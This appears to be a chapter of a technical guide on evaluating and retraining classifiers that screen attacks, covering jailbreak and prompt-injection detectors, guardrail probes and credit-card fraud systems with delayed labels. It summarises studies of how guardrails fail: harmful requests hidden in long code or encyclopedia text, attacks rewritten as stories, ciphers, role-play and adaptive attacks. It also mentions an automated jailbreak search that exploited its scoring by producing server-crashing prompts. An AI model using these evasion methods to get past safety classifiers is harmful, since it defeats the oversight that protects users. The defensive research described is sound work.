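Results at a fixed threshold are closer to what a user of the classifier would see. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the Llama probe caught 71% of jailbreaks and 70% of harmful requests from unseen datasets, and flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts. Performance on a particular dataset was hard to predict. The Llama probe caught 99% of the injections in InjecAgent, which are hidden in the output of software tools, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none of them.

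Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five only harmless prompts, so any feature that identified one of these datasets also predicted the label. A separate classifier could name a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy. This cannot fully explain the gap, which also appeared in datasets that contained both kinds of prompt. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including reweighting the data and removing the features that identified datasets, and none came close to closing it.

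When all the attacks are synthetic, each generator counts as a separate source. Training on one model's text and testing on another's, or on human-written text, shows whether the classifier depends on the first model's style. But two generators that follow the same written policy will both leave out whatever the policy leaves out, so testing across them won't reveal those gaps.

### Holding out a period

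A random split also mixes old and new attacks, so the classifier can train on attacks newer than those it is tested on. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued in *TESSERACT* that this had inflated published results for Android malware, where F1 scores of up to 0.99 made the problem look solved. A fair test requires every training example to be older than every test example, so they built a framework that enforces this and used it to evaluate three published classifiers on 129,000 apps spanning more than three years.

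They also required the test set to contain a realistic share of malware, because that share affects both precision and F1. A classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate has an F1 of 0.94 if half the test apps are malware, but 0.62 if only 1% are.

An extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time. Testing on several time splits in sequence therefore gives a better idea of how much a classifier's performance varies than a single split, which covers only one period.

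If a builder tests a classifier on attacks from the past six months, the language model that generates the synthetic training examples has to predate that period, as do the policy and any example attacks in the prompts. If the model's own training text describes the test attacks, the test will overstate how well the method prepares a classifier for attacks that nobody has described yet.

### Holding out an attack family

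A builder can estimate how a classifier might handle an unfamiliar attack family by withholding a known one. In the earlier example, the builder would remove every attack in family B and any policy rule that describes B, then generate new data, retrain and test on B. If recall on B fell from 90% to 20%, the classifier would probably do badly on other unfamiliar families. Repeating this for each family gives a range of results, which may be too optimistic because the families builders know about could be easier to recognise than those they have missed.

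The held-out family should also come from a different source. Fomin points out that the evaluation of an earlier detector, TaskTracker, held out types of attack but used the same datasets for training and testing. A detector tested this way can still benefit from recognising a dataset's style.

### The Gemini probes

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained activation probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks among the prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. To check for blind spots, they left several kinds of prompt out of training and used them only for testing.

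| Test set | Where it came from | Similar examples in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Short attacks | Security experts selected and labelled them | Yes |
| Multi-turn attacks | Synthetic conversations that gradually become malicious | Yes |
| Long attacks | Synthetic: harmful requests inserted into large amounts of code | No |
| Known jailbreaks | Synthetic: published tricks applied to the short attacks | No |
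| Rewritten attacks | Synthetic: Gemini 2.5 Pro turned each short attack into a narrative | No |
| Ordinary short prompts | Coding requests, mostly from users | Yes |
| Short harmless security questions | Security experts selected and labelled them | Yes |
| Multi-turn harmless security conversations | Synthetic | Yes |
| Long harmless prompts | Synthetic: users' coding requests combined with code | No |

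Four of the five attack sets were therefore synthetic. The fifth set, the short attacks, was not, but Kramár and colleagues do not say that any of them came from real attackers. The real user data served as harmless examples.

They set each probe's threshold using only short prompts and treated a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. The table shows results for three probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was asked to classify each prompt.

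| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe trained on short prompts | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe with long training examples | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
| Rolling-window probe trained on short prompts | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
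| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

The three probes' miss rates on short attacks are within 1.4 points of each other. A builder who tested only short attacks would not have learned that the first probe misses nearly nine in ten long attacks.

This happens because an attention probe scores every token and takes a weighted average, with more weight on tokens that look relevant. Suppose ten harmful tokens each get 150 times the weight of an ordinary token. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, they receive 60% of the total weight. The long harmless prompts in the study averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In an attack of that length, the same ten tokens would receive less than 0.2% of the weight, so the harmful request would hardly affect the score.

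Adding long examples to the training data cut the misses on long attacks to 1.3%, but training cost 22 times as much, mainly because the activations for such long prompts do not fit in the processors' memory. Once the test had revealed the blind spot, changing the probe's design was a cheap alternative. The rolling-window probe closed most of the gap without any long examples. It calculates the weighted average within each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest result, so harmless text elsewhere can't lower a harmful passage's score. Both remedies caused some false alarms on long harmless prompts, where the original probe had none.

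Neither remedy helped much with the rewritten attacks, and the three probes missed 36% to 43% of them. Two other probes missed only 4% and 14%, but they flagged at least 70% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Among the probes that rarely raised false alarms on ordinary traffic, the best missed 23% of the rewritten attacks. Rewriting can turn an attack into a harmless story, so Kramár and colleagues used an AI grader to check that Gemini's answer was harmful.

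These miss rates may understate what a determined attacker could achieve, because each rewritten attack came from a single attempt. The team first built a method that repeatedly revised its attacks using feedback, but dropped it because it was not significantly better. They also warn that automated attacks can go wrong. In early runs, a program searching for better jailbreaks began producing prompts so long that they crashed the server, because the scoring counted a missing answer as a success.

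Other classifiers also miss more harmful content in longer texts. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 13 guardrails (models that screen a chatbot's prompts and replies), including two at two strictness settings each. They hid harmful passages from existing benchmarks in harmless Wikipedia text. Average recall fell from 73% at 256 words to 23% at 32,768 words. WildGuard's recall fell from 86% to almost zero, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's fell only from 84% to 69%.

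To test whether length itself lowered recall, Chen and colleagues filled some of the long texts with copies of the harmful passage. Recall fell by 18 points, compared with 51 points when the filler was harmless, so most of the loss came from diluting the harmful passage with harmless text. The benchmark is synthetic, and real attackers may not hide requests in encyclopedia articles, but the test is easy to copy. A builder can take attacks that the classifier already catches and vary their length, their language, the number of turns and the position of the harmful part.

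### New prompts and changed tasks

Another test is to write new attacks and compare a classifier's accuracy on them with its accuracy on public benchmarks, which its developers may have used in training. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrails on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. The most accurate model overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

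The two figures aren't directly comparable, because 500 of the public prompts were harmless and only 10 of the new ones were. Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B, for example, passed 97% of harmless prompts and caught 22% of attacks over the whole study. A model with those rates on both sets would score 51% on the public prompts and 27% on the new ones. LlamaGuard scored 51.1% and 24.8%, so nearly all of its apparent decline came from the smaller share of harmless prompts in the new set.

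Qwen3Guard's decline was mostly real, since the published totals imply that it caught about 90% of the public attacks but between 29% and 36% of the new ones. Many of the new prompts put a request in a business or research setting, which suggests that the guardrail relied on openly harmful wording to recognize attacks.

Some of the new attack prompts, however, may be harmless. One asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which any employee might ask. A guardrail that passes it may be correct, even though the test counts this as a miss. Young created the new prompts in styles that seemed likely to succeed, so the results do not estimate a miss rate on real traffic. Young also acknowledges that the gap doesn't prove that Qwen3Guard had trained on the public benchmarks, since unfamiliar wording could have the same effect.

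A small gap between the two sets is not enough to recommend a model, because a classifier that flagged half of all prompts at random would have no gap. Young found the smallest gap, 6.5 points, for IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, but that model misclassified a third of harmless prompts.

A change of task can look like a failure to generalise. Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) report in *GuardNet* that the detector ProtectAI v2 had an F1 of 1.000 on their own test and 0.000 on a public benchmark, JBB-Behaviors. They take this as evidence that the detector had memorised known attacks. A language model wrote the 50 prompts in their test, and they acknowledge that these may repeat published attacks.

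The first test contained prompt injections and jailbreaks, while JBB-Behaviors measured whether a detector flags plainly worded harmful requests. ProtectAI v2 is a prompt-injection detector, and a plain request for malware contains no injection. Fomin also found that the detector caught 0% of harmful requests in other data. The zero therefore shows that the detector misses requests it wasn't built to catch, and provides no evidence of memorisation.

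The detector seems to have a blind spot within its own task. Fomin found that it caught only 8% of indirect injections, which are hidden in material that a model reads. Its perfect score on 50 prompts did not reveal this. Even if all 50 had been attacks, the 3/*n* rule would have put the upper bound on the miss rate at 6%, and only for attacks of the same kind.

The F1 score of zero is also mathematically odd. Neves and colleagues say they report the highest F1 that any threshold gives. Half of the 200 prompts in JBB-Behaviors are harmful, so flagging everything would score 0.667, and the highest F1 cannot be lower than that. Their own detector, GuardNet, scored 0.92 on the 50 prompts but 0.714 on JBB-Behaviors, only slightly better than flagging everything. It flagged 53% of the harmless prompts in JBB-Behaviors.

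### Attacks by people with a reason to succeed

In all of these tests, the builder or another researcher decided what to include. Attackers with something to gain will look for whatever the team overlooked, and they can change their approach after each failure. Fomin cites Nasr and colleagues, who in 2025 got past twelve recent defences by adapting their attacks to each one.

A single successful attack reveals a blind spot, but a lack of successes proves little. One version of Anthropic's classifiers, for example, held up in a bounty programme but not against outside experts. The attempts are not independent, so the 3/*n* rule does not apply and the results can't be used to estimate a miss rate.

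The successful attacks can give a rough idea of how many families remain undiscovered. A standard statistical method, the Good–Turing estimate, divides the number of families that appear exactly once by the total number of successes. If testers report 40 successes and 8 families appear only once, about one in five further successes should come from an unseen family. The estimate is imprecise because testers copy each other's ideas, but a high value is a good reason to continue testing.

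Once the builder has trained the classifier on an attack, that attack can no longer be used to test it, and prompts written against an old version are a weak test of a new one. Each major version therefore needs new attacks, preferably including some from people who have not worked on the system before.

### A short test plan

1. List the attack families, including those without any examples, and decide what recall each one needs before release.
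2. Split the original examples before any oversampling or rewriting, and keep all variants of an example together.
3. Set the threshold on real harmless traffic, and report recall for each family at that threshold, with the number of independent attacks tested. About 300 attacks without a miss are needed to bring the limit down to 1%.
4. Retrain without each source in turn, then without each family, and test on what was left out. Use all the data again for the final classifier.
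5. Set aside the most recent real attacks, and check that the generator and its prompts are older than they are.
6. Take attacks that the classifier catches and change their length, language, number of turns and wording, checking that each one is still harmful.
7. Read a sample of the misses and false alarms to make sure that the labels are right and that the test matches the classifier's task.
8. Pay outsiders to attack the complete system, and record the results before training on anything they find.

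## Retraining as attackers change: drift, late labels and rapid response

A classifier can get worse after release because attackers and ordinary users both change what they do. Builders respond by retraining it, but recent labels are hard to get. The label delay, the time between an event and finding out whether it was an attack, can be weeks for a card payment. Labels that arrive sooner mostly come from the classifier's alerts, so they describe attacks it already catches.

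### Which changes move the boundary

Three things can drift in the traffic that a classifier scores.

- The inputs drift when the mix of traffic changes. People may make more large purchases before Christmas, for example, without any given purchase becoming more likely to be fraudulent.
- The base rate drifts when attacks become more or less common but look the same as before.
- The meaning of the features drifts when the same features start to point to a different label. A payment from a new device stops being suspicious if a software update makes every customer's phone look new.

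The change in meaning is concept drift in the strict sense. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (Awad and Sengar, 2026) treats it as the only kind of drift that moves the decision boundary and requires the model to adapt, but a change in the base rate can move the boundary too. If fraud becomes twice as common, the odds of fraud double for every payment, by Bayes' theorem. The payments keep the same ranking, but one with a 0.6% probability of fraud now has a 1.2% probability and crosses the 1% threshold from the earlier cost example. The builder can correct the scores or move the threshold without retraining.

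When only the inputs drift, the correct boundary stays the same, but new inputs may fall where the classifier never learned it. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a jailbreak detector on one month of data and tested it on the next nine. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% because newer jailbreaks looked unlike those in its training data. This was not concept drift by the strict definition, since they assume that a prompt's correct label never changes.

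Some drift would happen even without a classifier, such as when shoppers' habits change over the holidays. Attackers cause the rest by adapting to the classifier, for example by splitting a payment that the bank would block. As they adapt, more attacks are of the kinds the classifier misses, for which the builder also has the fewest labels. Piet and colleagues assume that attackers do not adapt to the detector, so their figures don't account for this. A sharp fall in detected attacks soon after a release, without a matching fall in victims' complaints, may mean that attackers have changed methods instead of giving up.

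### How fraud teams learn from late labels

*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes how labels reach a working fraud system. The classifier ranks the day's payments, and investigators call the holders of the riskiest cards. The cardholders' answers label the recent payments on those cards almost immediately. The experiments assume that investigators can check 100 cards a day.

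Labels for all other payments arrive later. Some cardholders notice a fraud and dispute it, and the bank eventually treats undisputed payments as genuine. A fraud that both the classifier and the cardholder miss therefore enters the training data labelled as genuine.

The investigators' labels are recent but few, and they cover only suspicious payments. The delayed labels cover all payments but may describe methods that fraudsters have abandoned. Pooling the two would swamp the investigators' labels, so Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained a random forest on each and averaged the results:

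probability of fraud = 0.5 × investigators' forest + 0.5 × delayed forest

They tested this on more than 75 million online payments. With 100 cards checked each day, the combined model found more fraudulent cards than a single forest trained on the pooled labels. Equal weights did almost as well as the best weights chosen each day with hindsight.

The forest trained on investigators' labels also beat the pooled forest at choosing cards to check, but it was the worst model at ranking payments overall. It had learned to tell frauds from other suspicious payments, and its training data included few ordinary payments.

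To test how well the models adapted, the researchers joined pairs of non-consecutive months to create sudden changes in the data. The share of checked cards that were fraudulent fell by 7.7% for the combined model and by 12.5% for the forest trained on delayed labels alone. The fast labels therefore helped, even though they came from a biased sample.

### Why alerts preserve a blind spot

Suppose a bank handles 100,000 payments a day, including 60 familiar frauds and 40 of a new kind that the classifier scores as safe. Investigators check the 100 payments it ranks as riskiest and find 55 of the familiar frauds. Their labels contain no example of the new fraud, and retraining on them every night will not change that. The system still seems to work well because more than half of its alerts are correct.

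Complaints correct only some of the labels. If half of the new victims notice and report the fraud, 20 of each day's 40 cases eventually get the right label. The other 20 enter the training data as genuine payments and train the classifier to let the new fraud through. Misuse of a language model rarely leads to complaints at all.

Statisticians often correct a biased sample by giving more weight to the kinds of item it underrepresents. Each example gets a weight proportional to

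1 / probability that an item like it was selected.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried reweighting the investigators' labels, and it made the alerts less accurate. The payments most likely to be frauds were also the most likely to be selected, so the correction reduced their influence. Reweighting also cannot help with a new kind of fraud that has no chance of being selected, because the sample contains no examples of it.

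### Random audits

A random audit can select any payment, whatever its score. If the bank in the example audits 500 random payments a day, it can expect to find six of the new frauds in a month and has a 99.8% chance of finding at least one. With 100 audits a day, the chance of finding at least one is 70%. Six examples are too few to train on alone, but a builder can generate variants of them.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues considered asking investigators to check payments just because the labels would be informative, but rejected the idea as unrealistic. Each such check takes time from a riskier payment, and they expected investigators to ignore the requests. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) treats choosing which cards to check as a trade-off between exploitation (checking the cards most likely to be fraudulent) and exploration (checking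 cards that might reveal something new). Skipping exploration saves investigators time, but the team then has no way to know which frauds it is missing.

Audits also go out of date. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that past audits cannot guarantee the current fraud rate without an assumption about drift. Two banks could have identical records up to today, even if every payment approved this morning was genuine at one and fraudulent at the other. No calculation from those records can distinguish the banks until the labels for this morning's payments arrive.

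Deng's solution is to state in advance how fast the risk could rise, and to approve payments automatically only if

upper limit from the audits + assumed daily rise × average age of the labels ≤ acceptable fraud rate.

Suppose the bank accepts 1% fraud among approved payments and assumes that the rate rises by at most 0.02 percentage points a day. If the audited labels are 30 days old on average, the allowance for drift is 0.6 points, so the bank must show from the audits that the rate was below 0.4%. By the 3/*n* rule, that takes about 750 audited payments with no fraud, compared with 300 if the labels were fresh. If the labels are 50 days old on average, the allowance is the full 1 point, and no number of audits is enough. Deng's procedure is stricter because it also accounts for testing many thresholds on many dates.

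In simulated audits on three financial datasets, this method automated 84%, 67% and 81% of decisions when Deng assumed no drift. People still reviewed 24%, 46% and 43% of all cases, including the audits. Too few audits delayed automation, and too many created more work than they saved.

Random audits are much less practical for a chatbot. At the base rate in the earlier example, reviewers who read 500 random conversations a day would find one attack every 200 days. A strong language model could read a far larger random sample and pass suspicious cases to people, although it would miss some kinds of attack itself. The builder can also audit some groups, such as new accounts, more heavily, as long as every conversation has a known chance of selection. An attack found by auditing 1 conversation in 1,000 then counts as 1,000 attacks in the estimate of how many the classifier misses.

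### Oversampling with late labels

Late labels also cause problems for builders who generate examples from known attacks. Suppose fraudsters switch from large payments to small ones over 10 days, and labels take 20 days to arrive. For the first 20 days after the switch begins, every new label describes the old method. If the builder runs SMOTE on the labelled frauds during that time, it generates more large payments and may reinforce a boundary that no longer fits the current attacks.

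Awad and Sengar express this risk as a ratio:

*ρ* = label delay / time over which the drift happens

Here *ρ* is 20/10 = 2. If labels took 2.5 days, *ρ* would be 0.25, and the newest labels on day ten would be for examples from day 7.5, when the switch was three-quarters complete.

They ran 15 classifiers on six synthetic and six real data streams, for 1,260 runs. Six of the classifiers were ordinary streaming learners and nine used some form of resampling. In the synthetic streams, the rare class made up 10% to 30% of the data, and the label delays gave ratios of 0.25, 1 and 2 when drift was gradual. The timing of drift in the real streams was unknown, so they set the delays to 0.1%, 0.5% and 1% of each stream's length.

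The study compared oversampling with re-evaluation, in which the model scores an item again while its label is pending. The new prediction may be better because the model has since learned from other labels. On the synthetic streams, longer label delays lowered the G-mean of the original predictions, and re-evaluation recovered most of the loss.

Re-evaluation is less useful for stopping attacks than this suggests. The study counted only the last prediction for each case, made at most 100 labels before the true label arrived. A bank could still use that prediction to freeze an account, but the payment would have gone through long before.

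Awad and Sengar then tested whether resampling made re-evaluation more effective. For each resampling method and its matching ordinary learner, they calculated

(gain from re-evaluation with resampling) − (gain from re-evaluation without it).

On the real streams, only one of nine pairs showed a detectable difference. It combined a streaming version of SMOTE with naive Bayes, a simple learner that treats features as independent. The difference averaged 0.042 and was positive in all 15 cases, but those cases came from only five datasets, each tested with three delays. If each dataset counts as one independent result, five positive results out of five would not reach the usual 5% significance level. Other methods also performed better than this pair on every real stream, or equally well with fewer resources.

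Resampling could still have helped in the other pairs, which showed no difference, so the final scores are more informative. For example, the formula would give zero if resampling raised the G-mean from 0.60 to 0.75 before re-evaluation and from 0.70 to 0.85 afterwards.

| Real stream | Best ordinary learner | Best resampling method worth its cost | Extra training examples per original |
|---|---|---|---|
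| Forest cover | 0.893 | 0.916 | 10.1 |
| Card fraud | 0.897 | 0.902 | 0.25 |
| Insects | 0.875 | 0.879 | 1.3 |
| Credit applications (PAKDD) | 0.575 | 0.608 | 15.8 |
| Electricity | 0.786–0.804 | None | – |
| KDD Cup 1999 | 0.996 | None | – |

The scores are G-means after re-evaluation, so part of each gain may come from a shifted threshold. Only the winner on the insect data generated new examples, while the other three changed how often the learner trained on real ones.

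Recommendations from the synthetic streams did not carry over to real ones, so a builder who chose a method using simulated drift would probably have chosen badly. The method that scored highest on the synthetic streams was worth using on only one real stream, card fraud. Another method that had looked promising, which paired SMOTE with a nearest-neighbour learner, was not worth using on any real stream.

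The study provides little evidence about the delays that fraud teams face, because its public card data covers only two days. A delay of 1% is about half an hour, while real labels can take weeks. Awad and Sengar also argue that old synthetic attacks can do harm, but they did not measure this effect separately. Their argument is still a good reason to regenerate such examples whenever new labels arrive.

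### Rapid response to a new jailbreak

Language model developers can sometimes respond to a new attack before they have many labels. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a few examples of a new jailbreak are enough to block the rest of its family.

1. Collect one or more successful examples of the jailbreak.
2. Ask a language model to summarise the method and apply it to other harmful requests, making 1,000 attempts for each type of jailbreak.
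3. Fine-tune the classifier that screens prompts on these variants and an equal number of harmless prompts.
4. Set the threshold so that the system refuses as many harmless prompts as before.

The experiment used six types of jailbreak, including ciphers, gradual conversations and prompts packed with examples of bad behaviour. After the classifier had trained on one example of each type and its variants, the success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for new attacks of the same types and by a factor of more than 15 for altered versions. One altered version, for example, used Morse code when the training examples had used other codes.

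Much of this improvement came from the generated variants. With training on repeated copies of the original examples, the average attack success rate across both tests was 12%. With 1,000 generated attempts per type, it was about 1.3%. SMOTE often did no better than copying, but here the language model added information because it could separate a jailbreak's method from its subject and apply the method to new subjects.

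The researchers chose the altered versions themselves and appear to have prepared the test attacks in advance, so the attacks could not adapt to the retrained classifier. They trained and tested on harmless prompts from the same collection, so false alarms may be more common on other prompts. The method depends on someone noticing the first successful attack, and Peng and colleagues warn that it may be inadequate where a single harmful answer could cause great damage.

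### Retraining without new labels

Piet and colleagues tried to avoid needing people to find each new attack. Their detector labelled each week's prompts itself, then retrained on those labels. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the period, compared with 95.8% for a detector that never retrained. Retraining weekly on correct labels did no better than retraining on the detector's own labels.

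The data made self-labelling unusually safe. About one prompt in six was a jailbreak, so over 99% of the prompts that such a detector flags would be real attacks. At the base rate in the earlier chatbot example, about 99% of the prompts labelled as attacks in the new training data would be harmless. The jailbreaks also changed slowly. The researchers drew 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks from 76 templates, in proportions based on votes on a website.

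Self-labelling also preserves blind spots, because the detector labels every attack it misses as harmless. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second method that tests what a prompt does. When a response looks harmful, a language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the request inside it. The system then combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests, each from a different category. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the prompt counts as a jailbreak.

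This method missed 4.1% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of about 1%, so it was less accurate than the retrained detector on familiar attacks. But it found some machine-generated jailbreaks that the detector missed. It is better suited to finding possible jailbreaks for people to check than to labelling training data automatically.

Another trigger for retraining, used in *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), is a prompt that looks statistically unlike the training data. This can work for a strange new format, but harmful content in ordinary language may not look unusual. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested AdaptiveGuard on three new kinds of harmful content, and the trigger never fired for two of them.

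### A system in production

Ming and colleagues describe the system that the security company Sangfor has used since April 2026 to update its classifier. Sangfor staff confirm each new threat and supply at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. Language models then write around 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. If the threat is a new jailbreak, the models apply its style to both harmful and harmless requests, and if it is a new subject, they write harmless questions about it.

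The system concentrates training on examples the current classifier gets wrong or classifies with low confidence. It then retrains the original base model on the data kept from every round. A new version goes into use if its F1 on the new threat is at least 95 out of 100 and its F1 on every earlier threat has fallen by no more than five points. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 for the company's manual process. In two months the system handled 14 of 15 new threats, failing on attacks in a language for which its generators were weak.

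The table shows F1 scores on six of the threats, in the order the company dealt with them. The test prompts came mainly from customers' traffic.

| New threat | Original classifier | Just before training on the threat | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation that could cause injury | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
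| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Mathematical disguises | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

The last column is strong evidence that synthetic variants of a confirmed threat help with real traffic. The middle column shows that this protection carries over only weakly to other threats. After training on five other threats, the classifier had gained only about 11 points on mathematical disguises. Rapid response extends coverage one family at a time, after an attack in that family has got through.

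For role-play prompts, the problem was instead false alarms. The original classifier caught 97% of harmful prompts but also flagged 67% of harmless ones. After the update, it caught 98% of harmful prompts and flagged only 1.7% of harmless ones. The harmless half of the synthetic data mattered most for this threat. Ming and colleagues do not report how often the updated classifier flags ordinary traffic, which would determine the number of false alarms in practice.

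### Replacing synthetic examples with real ones

Generated examples can also help a builder find real attacks. In active learning, the classifier's scores determine which unlabelled items people read. Suppose reviewers can read 10,000 of the 10 million conversations in the earlier example. A random sample would probably contain no attacks. If the 10,000 highest-scoring conversations include half of the attacks, reviewers would find 50. They can also read conversations that score near the threshold, where a label is most likely to correct the classifier.

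OpenAI's 2023 moderation system, which detects unwanted content, is an early example. Its developers started with synthetic data in categories where they had few real examples, then replaced that data with rare real cases they found through active learning. The synthetic data only had to produce a classifier good enough to make the search worthwhile.

Active learning still misses attacks with low scores. Sangfor's system adds a search for conversations whose meaning is far from anything in the training data. It groups these conversations and shows staff any group of at least 30. This could reveal a subject that nobody has named yet, but ten careful requests from one attacker would be too few to reach that threshold. Reviewers should therefore spend some of their time on random samples and outside reports.

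### A maintenance routine

The rest of the routine depends on good records. For each decision, the builder should log the score, the threshold, the classifier's version and the eventual label with its date. If someone reviewed the item, the log should also show whether an alert, a complaint or an audit prompted the review and, for an audit, how likely the item was to be selected. Each synthetic example needs a record of its attack family, the generator and prompt that produced it, and the date of any real attack it was based on.

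Each week, the team can review a random sample of traffic along with the alerts to estimate how many attacks the classifier misses. It can add the reviewed items to the training set once it has replaced them in the test set with new ones. A second random sample, taken from harmless traffic, shows whether false alarms are rising.

Retraining on a regular schedule handles gradual drift. How often to retrain depends on how quickly labels arrive, since daily retraining gains little if the newest labels are a month old. Paying for faster reviews may then help more. The builder should also retrain as soon as people confirm a new attack family. Automatic drift alarms are a weaker reason to retrain. In Awad and Sengar's study, a detector found 74 changes in the insect data, yet late labels hardly affected performance on that data.

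Before each release, the team should compare the old and new versions of the classifier on every known attack family and on ordinary traffic, and keep the old version in case the new one fails. People should confirm the examples that trigger an update, because an attacker who inserts false ones could teach the classifier to ignore an attack.

How long to keep old synthetic data depends on the setting. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained on only the latest 15 to 30 days of payments, because spending habits and fraud both change. Ming and colleagues kept examples from every earlier threat, because an old jailbreak is still harmful and takes almost no effort to try again. A month with few attacks from one family is therefore a poor reason to delete that family's examples. Better reasons are that a policy change has made their labels wrong, that the features no longer mean the same thing, or that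 recent real examples now train the classifier better.

To check the last of these, the builder can retrain from the base model without the old batch and compare the two versions on recent real attacks and harmless traffic. If recall for that family holds up and false alarms do not rise, the builder can remove the batch from the training set. The builder should archive it so that later versions can be tested against it in case the attack returns.
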